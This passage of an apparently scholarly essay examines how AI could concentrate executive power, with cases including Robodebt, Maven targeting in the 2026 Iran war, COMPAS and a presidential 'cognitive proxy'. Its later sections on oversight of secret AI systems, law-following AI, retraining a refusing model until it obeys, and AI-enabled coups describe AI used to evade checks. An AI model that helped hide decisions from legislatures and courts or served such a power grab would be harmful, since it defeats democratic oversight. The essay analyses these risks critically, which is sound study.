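In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen, and some recipients used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September 2026 the government was preparing to make the payments, which go to about 125,000 people, exempt from tax.

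Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and it can make an agency attend a hearing. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, believes these rules would have led it to act on Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that the department could still have avoided a ruling by settling the case, roughly as it tried to do with Masterton.

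Similar problems have come up since. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined another automated process, which cancelled unemployed people's benefits. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the ombudsman's report, describes computer systems that did not match the intent of the law. But politicians now react faster. In November 2026 the treasurer confirmed a pause on the tax office's letters about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them with Robodebt (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*).

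### How far misconduct explains it

Robodebt may have had more to do with dishonest officials than with the volume of enforcement. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a preface printed in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In-house lawyers had raised the problem in late 2014. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a paper noting that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the draft cabinet submission stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention income averaging.

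The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people, and its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) says that one, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and that the other, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017.

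The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison, who later became prime minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The royal commission had been harsher, finding that he let cabinet be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. No court has decided whether officials committed misfeasance (knowing abuse of office), because the government settled that claim.

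Robodebt would probably have been stopped at least once if officials had been honest about it. If cabinet had seen the 2014 advice, it would have had to ask parliament to change welfare recipients' entitlements retrospectively, which the royal commission thought would have met strong opposition. The ombudsman might have published his doubts in April 2017, when most of the harm was still avoidable, if he had been given a truthful account.

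Misconduct best explains how the scheme started and why the ombudsman missed its central flaw, but the way the review system worked explains why the department could lose hundreds of appeals and hardly change what it did. Nobody had to lie to keep the tribunal's decisions unpublished or appeals rare. The tribunal had long kept its first-level decisions private, partly to protect recipients, and that did little damage while officers checked 20,000 files a year by hand. Few people appealed because the letters were confusing and the sums were often too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

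For premise 3, Robodebt is good evidence that an agency can act beyond a tribunal's reach for years while obeying every order it receives. It is much weaker evidence that an agency can escape the courts altogether. The government stopped using income averaging within months of its lawyers telling it that it would lose, and later repaid what it had taken.

### Catching every violation

Most Robodebt letters were about violations that may never have happened. Accurate AI could create a different problem by finding nearly every real violation.

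Law today depends on enforcement discretion, the freedom of police, prosecutors and agencies to leave some violations unpunished. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so officials have to choose which violations to pursue. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI removes the need to choose. He calls this perfect enforcement, and it is one of five ways he expects AI to concentrate power in the presidency.

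American courts have mostly stayed out of decisions about whether to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. One reason was that agencies have limited resources and must decide how to use them. If software can detect every violation and prepare every notice, this reason becomes much weaker, and an agency that leaves a violator alone is deliberately favouring them.

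Courts might respond by reviewing more closely how agencies choose whom to pursue. Until they did, an agency could know of every violation and still choose which ones to act on. It could prosecute its critics and overlook the same conduct by its friends. A critic who complained of unequal treatment would need to find out whom the agency had spared, and the agency would hold those records.

A president could also choose to enforce a law against everyone who breaks it. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies every person who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers after all of them. The US Constitution requires the president to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Judges have accepted partial enforcement because total enforcement was impossible, but a president with such a system could argue that Congress's laws require total enforcement. Total enforcement would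 be less strange in Germany, where prosecutors must in principle pursue every offence for which they have enough evidence, although they can drop minor cases.

Rozenshtein's argument is strongest on penalties. He says legislators set harsh ones expecting officials to concentrate on serious cases and ignore most small ones. Suppose a legislature sets a fine of 500 for speeding, knowing that police catch about one offence in fifty. A driver who speeds slightly once a week then pays about 520 a year on average. If cameras catch every offence, the same driver pays 26,000 a year, even though the law hasn't changed. The fine would have to fall to 10 to bring the yearly total back to 520.

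Drivers would slow down well before they had paid 26,000, and fewer people might die on the roads. The total is more realistic where people can't easily change what they do or don't know they are breaking a rule, as when a small business fills in a complicated form wrongly every month. Legislators could lower the fine, but they would have to find time for a bill that opponents could call soft on offenders. Until then, the agency would be imposing punishments that the legislature had never really chosen.

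Perfect enforcement would also add cases to the queue in the backlog example. Most violations now lead to no decision, but if an agency issued a notice for every violation, each notice would be a decision that someone could challenge.

### Laws that people cannot break

A government could avoid a court backlog by making violations impossible. If a car detects the speed limit and cannot exceed it, there are no speeding fines for drivers to appeal or judges to review. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) criticises this ideal and the related ideal of laws precise enough to specify exactly what each person must do. He borrows an example from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in which a driver with twelve years' experience gets a limit of 51.2 miles an hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. The legislature would set only the goal of safe and smooth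 traffic, and software would turn it into an instruction for each driver, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective.

Günther, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, objects that this would move lawmaking to the executive, because that is the branch that deals with individual circumstances. He also argues that the state would know almost everything about each person, while citizens would know only their own instructions. Citizens could then no longer put themselves in one another's position, he argues, and solidarity between them would collapse.

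Robodebt's victims could sue together because the department had used the same crude method on all of them, and anyone could quickly see why dividing a year's pay by 26 might give the wrong answer. If a model had weighed hundreds of facts about each person, the department might have made far fewer errors, but one debt might have been wrong because of a misread payslip and another because of a mixed-up employer name. Lawyers would have struggled to find one question that settled every case, and a single ruling would have been much less likely to correct thousands of notices.

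Günther's other main worry is that people who no longer decide whether to obey will lose their capacity for moral judgment, and with it their ability to criticise the law. He supports this with philosophy rather than measurements, and ticket barriers and speed bumps haven't obviously had that effect. But breaking a law has sometimes been the way to get it changed. In 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. Two people then opened a birth control clinic, the state convicted and fined them, and in 1965 the Court struck the ban down. If a technical system had stopped the clinic from opening, that prosecution could not have happened, though someone might have found another way to sue.

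The same history complicates the argument against enforcement. Connecticut's law stayed on the books while the state left most people alone, and judges saw no reason to deal with it until enforcement gave them a case to decide.

Günther sees little objection to a chip that slows a car automatically or stops a drunk person from starting it, and he treats microdirectives as a question of degree. But it is hard to tell when many harmless devices add up to the system he fears, and he doesn't offer a way to do so.

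### The case for consistent enforcement

Enforcement discretion allows mercy, but it also lets officials act on their prejudices. An officer who can let a speeding driver go will let some kinds of people go more often than others. Software that treated identical violations identically would remove this discretion, and people who have always been treated badly under it may see little loss in that. Rozenshtein concedes that the result could be more consistent, accurate and just than human enforcement.

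Consistent enforcement could also put pressure on legislators. If every driver who went slightly too fast got a fine, so would judges, journalists and members of parliament, and the limit might soon change. President Ulysses Grant made this argument in 1869, when he promised to enforce every law because he knew "no method to secure the repeal of bad or obnoxious laws so effective". The pressure is strongest when a rule affects people with votes and influence. Robodebt affected welfare recipients, and ministers responded to early complaints by using the media to attack the people who made them. Total enforcement of immigration law would affect people who can't vote.

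Agencies could keep their discretion but make it less arbitrary by publishing rules on which violations they will ignore, such as driving less than five miles an hour over the limit, and applying those rules to everybody. Software would make this easier because it could record every case in which an official departed from the rules. A court could then check one published rule instead of thousands of private decisions.

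AI could also speed up review, as it already helps police process documents faster. In the backlog example, a tribunal whose members worked four times as fast would hear 10,000 cases a year, but its queue would still grow by 10,000 a year. To keep up, the tribunal would have to work eight times as fast, or the agency would have to correct most of its own errors before sending the notices.

Software might help more by finding cases that raise the same issue. A language model could have searched every first-level tribunal decision in Australia and shown that members kept rejecting the same calculation. In 2017, only the tribunal and the government could have run such a search, because nobody else had the decisions.

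## What courts and legislatures depend on inside the executive

Courts and legislatures learn most of what they know about the executive from the executive itself. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, he relied on officials to hand over their legal advice, and at first they left out the part that mattered. An agency can weaken a check by withholding information even when it makes few enough decisions for others to review, so premise 3 also covers influence over the checking bodies themselves. Judges have started to use software that others designed. Courts and legislatures also depend on people inside government who refuse unlawful orders or tell outsiders about them.

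### The double black box

About a century ago, in *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing a trained official to an amateur facing an expert. Officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret, and Weber considered the official secret an invention of bureaucracy. He accepted that armies and diplomats need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond that need because a badly informed parliament is weak. In 1918 he argued that the German parliament needed a right of inquiry so it could get facts without relying on officials' goodwill.

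The officials Weber described understood the secrets they kept, but officials who use AI may not. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks 2025) describes an AI system whose reasoning even its designers can't fully explain, sitting inside a second box of national security secrecy. That secrecy includes classified files and, in American courts, a privilege that lets the government withhold sensitive evidence. A senator with the right clearance could read what the system recommended and still not learn why, while a computer scientist who might be able to find out probably has no clearance.

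Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, explains how the use of AI in national security would hamper oversight. Government lawyers would struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor had trained it. Members of Congress might not know whether analysts had used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or how much a weapon did on its own before it killed civilians, so they might not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that they may not much want to investigate, since both parties think AI is the key to competing with China.

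Government secrecy can hinder oversight of an AI system as much as the system's own opacity does. Human decisions are opaque too, as *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* points out, because the reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them. Investigators can rerun an AI system on the same case many times, changing one fact each time, which they can't do with a human official. But they need the system and the data it had when the decision was made, so they can't run this test if the government keeps either secret.

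Congress has sometimes forced the executive to be less secretive about surveillance. It required the government to consider declassifying important rulings by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret. Patel notes that the public has since learned from these rulings how certain programmes work, although the government usually blacks out parts of the text. Deeks expects the same court to ask about the training data and error rates of AI systems before it approves surveillance of individuals. Patel isn't sure the court would ask, but thinks Congress could require agencies to provide this information.

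The speed of military AI could make it harder for courts and legislatures to learn what the executive is doing in time to check it. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign system probing the American power grid before dawn. A US military AI detects the intrusion and disables the attacker's air defences within three minutes, using authority that officers delegated in advance. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from the news. The US military already relied heavily on software to find targets in a war it fought in 2026.

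### The Maven system in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and plan attacks. Rozenshtein says that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do what used to take 2,000. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, senior US officials said Maven had helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

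A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each, because planners can prepare a list weeks ahead and many teams can work at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer needed half an hour per target. Then 42 lawyers working 12-hour shifts could review a thousand in a day. Review falls behind when software produces many more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators had for review was "exceedingly small".

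On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts range from 156 to about 175. In March the New York Times reported that a US military investigation had also provisionally found the United States responsible (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

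Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg's sources said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, although the targeting software contained such alerts.

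Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people for the strike. They said reviewers had outdated information and little reason to doubt that the site was military, even though public information and satellite images showed a school. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment.

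These accounts are compatible, though they assign blame differently. If they are right, the central mistake was an out-of-date record, and someone with access could have found it without understanding how an AI system reasons. In that case, government secrecy (the outer box) did more than the AI's opacity (the inner box) to keep Congress and the public from learning the cause. Militaries also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

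Congress has learned little about how the military used AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, didn't know whether a person always approved the strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. The National (2026) reported that a group of Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March to ask what part AI and Maven had played.

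In June, senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report of its investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Investigators had reportedly already handed in the report. Senator Schiff's office (2026) said they did so in April and that senior officers had been reviewing it ever since. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

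None of this shows that AI took a power away from Congress. Legislators didn't approve individual air strikes before AI was used, and an administration can withhold an embarrassing report whether or not AI helped choose the targets. Rogers's answer is better evidence for Deeks's worry about lack of interest than for her worry about opaque machines. Republicans lost the midterms on 3 November, so Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report from January 2027, more than ten months after the strike.

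### Who chooses the cut-off

Courts could also come to depend on others for the tools they use to decide cases. Christoph Winter's *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* considers a future AI that matches or beats human judges at every part of judging. Winter expects people to question its democratic legitimacy, which would let legislators justify writing ever more specific rules that leave it little discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for the law, or for choosing a biased system. Even parties that valued judicial independence might then give in and restrict the system further. In this argument, courts lose power mainly to the legislature, although Winter is very uncertain where that power would end up.

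Michaels fears that if machines replaced judges, there would be fewer lawyers and law professors, and nobody would react when officials abused their authority. Winter replies that public attention might move from dramatic cases to lawmaking, where it could do more good.

People who design software for courts could gain power over judges much sooner, without replacing any of them. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a defendant will commit a crime if released. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved, and R the harm of releasing someone who offends. Jail does less expected harm than release when pR is greater than (1 − p)J, or

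p > J / (J + R)

If jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who will offend are equally bad mistakes, the cut-off for jail is a 50 per cent probability of offending. If the mistaken release is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 25 per cent, and if the mistaken jailing is three times as bad, it rises to 75 per cent. Better data can improve the estimate of a person's probability of offending but can't settle how bad each mistake is. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" on a form may therefore be accepting someone else's moral judgment about how to weigh the two mistakes.

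This problem has arisen with COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Winter says that more than 20 American jurisdictions use it for bail and sentencing decisions, although its formula is a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, though the defendant who brought the case never got to examine the formula. The court required that the score not determine the sentence and that judges receive written warnings about its limits.

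In *Code is law* (2025), Christoph Engel, Lorenz Linhardt and Marcel Schubert tested which mistakes COMPAS tends to make, using Florida records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. They found that its predictions favour jailing over release. They removed most of this bias, which made the predictions more accurate overall and less skewed against Black and young defendants, but slightly increased the risk of releasing someone who would commit a new crime before trial. They argue that the trade-off between protecting innocent defendants and protecting future victims should be an explicit choice, not one hidden in code.

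### When judges ignore the score

The COMPAS study compares predictions with what defendants did, so it can't show how far judges followed the predictions. If judges ignored the predictions, the designers had little power over them. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky suggests that judges often depart from risk assessments. A 2011 state law required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail, and made release without cash bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

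Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases. The law clearly changed how judges set bail at first, but they released only slightly more people before trial, and over the following years they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased. These results are much less impressive than the simulations for New York, partly because a simulation assumes that judges follow the model's recommendations.

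Kentucky is therefore evidence against the idea that software takes over a court's decisions unnoticed. But Alex Albright found that the judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A legislature that read such studies might reduce judges' freedom to depart from the score. Winter describes roughly this process, but with an advanced AI instead of a simple checklist.

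Judges in China have had stronger reasons to go along with the software. Since about 2016 the country has been building "smart courts", whose systems find similar past cases and draft documents. Some also warn judges when a proposed sentence differs too much from earlier ones. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. That December the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that barred AI from deciding cases in place of judges, limited its results to reference, and allowed users to stop using it. Practice probably varies between courts.

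A judge's written explanation for an override matters more when a superior reads it. Kentucky voters elect their judges, so no court president can delay a judge's promotion for too many overrides. Chinese judges have superiors inside the court, all of them led by the Communist Party. Warnings about unusual sentences may stop a corrupt or careless judge, but they also let those superiors see which judges depart from the standard. This gives power to whoever sets the standard and sees the departures, which in China means senior judges and the party more than the police.

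A system in Shanghai could strengthen courts against the police. In 2017, at the request of the Communist Party's central commission for legal affairs, the city's high court began to develop the 206 system, software that checks criminal evidence for gaps and contradictions. Police and prosecutors use it too, so they can apply judges' standards of evidence before a case reaches trial. But it might also make acquittals rarer, because a judge may find it awkward to doubt evidence that has already passed the shared system's checks. Since the same party commission oversees the police, prosecutors and courts, we can't tell from Shanghai what would happen where judges are independent.

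### Officials who refuse and officials who talk

Courts and legislatures have no police or soldiers to match the executive's, so they count on some of its officials to obey the law when a leader doesn't. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and the House of Representatives began to consider impeachment.

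O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why officials might refuse to break the law. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse, a later president's prosecutors could charge them if they don't, and they have their own moral and political commitments. AI systems would have none of these reasons to refuse by default.

Officials also expose abuses that would otherwise stay hidden. American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, and the public found out the next year, after a former soldier wrote to members of Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They expect governments to design AI systems to protect secrets, and fear that leaders would therefore give those systems their most controversial work.

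AI could reduce leaks from an agency even if it isn't perfectly obedient, because the agency may need fewer people. Suppose that each person who knows about a serious abuse has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is about 86 per cent if 2,000 people know (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) and about 2 per cent if 20 do. The 0.1 per cent is invented, but the two staff numbers are Rozenshtein's figures for Project Maven.

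People inside the executive have never been a reliable check on it. Most of the soldiers at My Lai who received unlawful orders obeyed them, and Australian officials kept quiet for years about their own lawyers' doubts over Robodebt. Civil servants can also obstruct lawful orders they dislike. AI systems can record every instruction they receive and every step they take, which would be better evidence than a witness's memory of a meeting. But the agency would hold the record, so investigators could get it only if the agency cooperated or obeyed an order to hand it over.

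Deeks suggests that technology companies might act as an outside check on the executive. Patel doubted this in 2025 because the companies were pushing for more military AI and warning against regulation. In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI over concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully automated attacks. The Pentagon retaliated by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. NOTUS also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's software to plan bombings in Iran even though officials had announced a ban on it. If a company refuses to sell, the government can punish it and look for another supplier.

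### The cognitive proxy

Rozenshtein's lecture outlines five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Constant AI-driven attacks could turn emergency powers into permanent ones. Software could enforce every law against every violator. Government propaganda could drown out critics, since the US Constitution's protection of free speech doesn't restrict what the government itself says. The double black box could hide military decisions. These four extend what a president can do. The fifth, which he calls a cognitive proxy, would use AI to give the president much closer control over the officials who act on the president's behalf.

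American presidents have little practical control over most of the executive, which has nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein quotes President Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a general, would give orders in the White House "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein estimates that even a very well-informed president can follow only 20 or 30 issues. Officials settle the rest, and some delay or reinterpret instructions they don't like.

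A cognitive proxy would begin with a language model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to submit memos and decisions to the model, which would compare them with what the president would probably want. It could produce a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food even if the president had never thought about either. From time to time, staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct its mistakes.

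Rozenshtein sees an early sign of this in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team close to the White House, set up an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to its emails. He admits he doesn't know how far the team got.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith is sceptical that a model could act as a proxy for the president. In September 2025 the US military struck a boat near Venezuela a second time, and President Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubts that a model could have predicted this better than the commanders. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable and that the proxy would help least with such prominent decisions. But it would only have to reflect the president's wishes better than existing officials do,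 and he thinks it might in routine matters that nobody near the president follows.

His clearest example is asylum. An agency could run every application through a scoring model, and the White House could set the model to reject or accept nearly everyone. Each applicant would get an individual decision with its own reasons, so a judge reviewing one refusal might not see that someone had changed the setting. But a court that discovered the change could stop a single central instruction much more easily than it could correct the habits of thousands of officials.

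Goldsmith also doubts that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. He adds that a president might prefer many models, each trained on a trusted expert, because it is worth delegating to experts. Rozenshtein accepts both points but replies that making the presidency even 10 per cent more powerful would be a huge change.

### A model in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that presidents would gain more from AI that sends information up to them than from AI that sends their views down. DiNapoli imagines a central model that only the president uses. It would draw on separate AI agents, each with its own data, for subjects such as defence and the treasury or tasks such as legal analysis. A president facing something like the Cuban missile crisis could hear from human advisers, then ask the model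 to compare courses of action.

DiNapoli thinks presidents will adopt such a model because their own staff and company bosses already use AI. In one industry survey, 44 per cent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision if AI gave them reason to. Most federal restrictions on AI come from executive orders and agency rules, which don't legally bind the president. Privacy rights would still limit the data the model could use, and a president who merely followed its recommendations might be unconstitutionally delegating some duties. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber.

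The Oval Office model would affect Congress differently from a cognitive proxy, because it could leave investigators with fewer witnesses. When a president discusses a plan with ten advisers, an investigating committee has ten possible witnesses, but if the president discusses it with software, the committee may have only a log. A log could be enough. In 1974, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he resigned just over two weeks later. A federal law now requires presidents to preserve their records, and DiNapoli suggests that Congress could fund the model on the condition that it store the president's questions and its answers. But presidents can claim that their deliberations are confidential, and courts would have to decide how far that claim covers a conversation with a machine.

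### Voters, presidents and officials

Goldsmith asks Rozenshtein why tighter control over officials would be a bad thing, since voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly in cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. If people vote for stricter or looser asylum rules, career officials who quietly resist the change frustrate the voters as well as the president.

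Robodebt gives this argument some support. If a reliable model had read all the files and warned the responsible minister about the 2014 legal advice, the anti-corruption commission could hardly have blamed his departments for what he missed. Such a warning would help most in a parliamentary system, where the lower house can remove the government. It would help less in the United States, where presidents have fixed terms and can't run again after their second.

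Rozenshtein suggests that supporters of a stronger president should imagine the same AI tools in the hands of someone they oppose. He also thinks a balance between president, Congress and civil service may express the will of the people better than one person's preferences do. Elections give voters little control over individual decisions, because each voter has one vote to cast on thousands of them. Voters can also punish only what they hear about. An AI system that faithfully carried out the president's wishes and kept all his secrets would make him more powerful, but it might not make him more answerable unless other rules forced him to disclose more.

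### AI that refuses illegal orders

Some legal scholars propose "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful instructions much as commercial chatbots already refuse some dangerous requests. For example, it would refuse a minister's instruction to delete files that a court had ordered the department to keep.

A model's refusal could in one respect be a stronger check than human conscience. Nixon needed only one willing official, and found one on the third attempt. If every copy of a model refuses the same order, a leader can't keep asking until one agrees. But the leader could try to have the model retrained or replaced, perhaps in secret, and if that worked, every copy would obey.

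Rozenshtein says researchers still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Lawyers often disagree about this. Within the US executive, officials normally follow the opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that presidents increasingly use these opinions to shield legally doubtful actions. A model that accepted every such opinion would refuse very little, but one that relied on its own reading of the law could block an elected government by mistake or because of a choice its developer had made.

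Court orders are an easier place to start because a judge has already decided what the law requires in a particular case. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply with such orders automatically. But Robodebt showed that obeying each order is not enough, so designers would also have to teach the system to apply a ruling to similar cases.

Congress could require the executive's AI systems to follow the law, but a president could veto the bill, and Rozenshtein sees open constitutional questions about how far Congress may regulate those systems. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a classified model had refused unlawful orders.

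An AI system that refused illegal orders would replace only part of the check that human officials provide, because officials can also reveal secret programmes to the public. Government lawyers and the secret surveillance court had approved the phone-records programme that Edward Snowden exposed, so a model that deferred to them would have had no grounds to refuse. Organisations sued within days of the leak, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in their case that Congress had never authorised the programme.

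## Whether the balance can shift without anyone intending it

From 2006, a secret court approved the phone-records programme that Snowden later exposed, and Congress cut it back in 2015. So a check can recover after failing for nine years. Under premise 4, AI would leave the checking bodies no time to recover, and under premise 5 this could happen even if everyone involved had ordinary motives. AI systems haven't existed long enough to settle either point, but older technologies have changed who decides on war and taxes.

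### Institutional drift

Institutional drift occurs when what a rule or institution does changes because its surroundings changed while its text stayed the same. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the US minimum wage as an example. The law sets it in dollars without adjusting for inflation, so it loses value unless Congress passes a new law. It stayed at 7.25 dollars an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so by 2025 it bought about a third less.

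Their own definition is narrower, because it requires someone to hold the rule in place deliberately. An employer who wants a lower minimum wage, for example, doesn't need the law repealed, but only needs to stop Congress from updating it. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen leave intent out and define drift as a change in the impact of existing rules caused by a change in their environment. Only this second kind fits premise 5 completely, since it can happen while nobody is paying attention.

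Hacker and colleagues say drift depends on how sensitive a rule is to its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. All three factors make courts prone to drift. The number of cases they can hear properly depends on the number of judges. That number rarely rises automatically with the number of official decisions, and a legislature has to fund new judges. Galvin and Hacker (2020) say in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift is especially common in the United States because its politics so often ends in deadlock.

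Drift differs from conversion, in which people choose to redirect a rule to a new purpose. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but companies persuaded federal courts to use it against trade unions. AI could lead to either drift or conversion. It would be drift if judges had half as much time for each warrant as before, and closer to conversion if police used an old power to patrol as their authority for scanning faces.

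Whether a check recovers in time depends on how fast its surroundings are changing. Suppose an agency's decisions grow by 20 per cent a year and the courts' review capacity grows by 5 per cent. If the courts can review everything at the start, the share they can review after t years is

(1.05 / 1.20)ᵗ

After five years the share is 51 per cent. The legislature notices and pays for enough extra judges to close the gap at that point. They start work three years later, when the share has fallen to 34 per cent, and raise it to only 67 per cent. If the agency's decisions had stopped growing in year five, the same judges would have been more than enough. Premise 4 therefore holds only if AI keeps increasing the number of decisions for longer than it takes to recruit judges. The growth rates in this example are invented.

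### Degrees of intention

The balance of power can sometimes shift without anyone foreseeing it. A legislature might give agencies 20 days to answer auditors' questions, which is reasonable while procedures change once a year. If an agency later updates its software every week, its answers will describe a system it no longer uses, even though neither the legislators nor the engineers did anything wrong.

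In other cases people see what is coming but can't stop it alone. Suppose a legislator values the balance between institutions at 100 points, and she would lose local support worth 5 points to her if she voted against a popular police bill. If her vote has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the result, opposing the bill gains her 2 points on average but loses her 5, so she votes for it. If her colleagues reason the same way, the bill passes, even though each of them would have been better off if they had all opposed it.

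People can also exploit a shift that others began innocently. For example, one minister might merge tax, travel and phone records to catch benefit fraud, and a later minister could use them to find out who has been talking to journalists. Premise 5 is true of the first minister but not the second. A leader planning an AI-enabled coup could likewise start with systems that earlier governments bought to save money.

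### Nuclear weapons and the power to declare war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. In August 1787 the delegates changed the draft's wording from "make war" to "declare war", which left the president free to repel sudden attacks. At the time, an enemy fleet needed weeks to cross the Atlantic. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour, and a president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. The exception for sudden attacks now covers the most destructive war the country could fight, though nobody has changed the clause. Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that control of nuclear weapons increased the power of the presidency as a whole.

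Deliberate choices first gave the president control of American nuclear weapons, although the result looks like drift. In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. A 1948 policy confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. Missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour arrived about a decade later, so lack of time can't explain why Congress had no say. Truman wanted to keep the decision away from his generals, so presidential control was a check on the armed forces before it became a problem for Congress. Even the ten-minute limit on the president's decision is partly a choice, because American submarines could survive a surprise attack and retaliate much later.

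Missiles don't explain why Truman sent troops to Korea in June 1950 without asking Congress either. Congress was in session and could have voted within days, and it then funded the war. It last declared war in 1942. It has since authorised several wars by resolution, but none of them involved a nuclear attack that left no time for debate.

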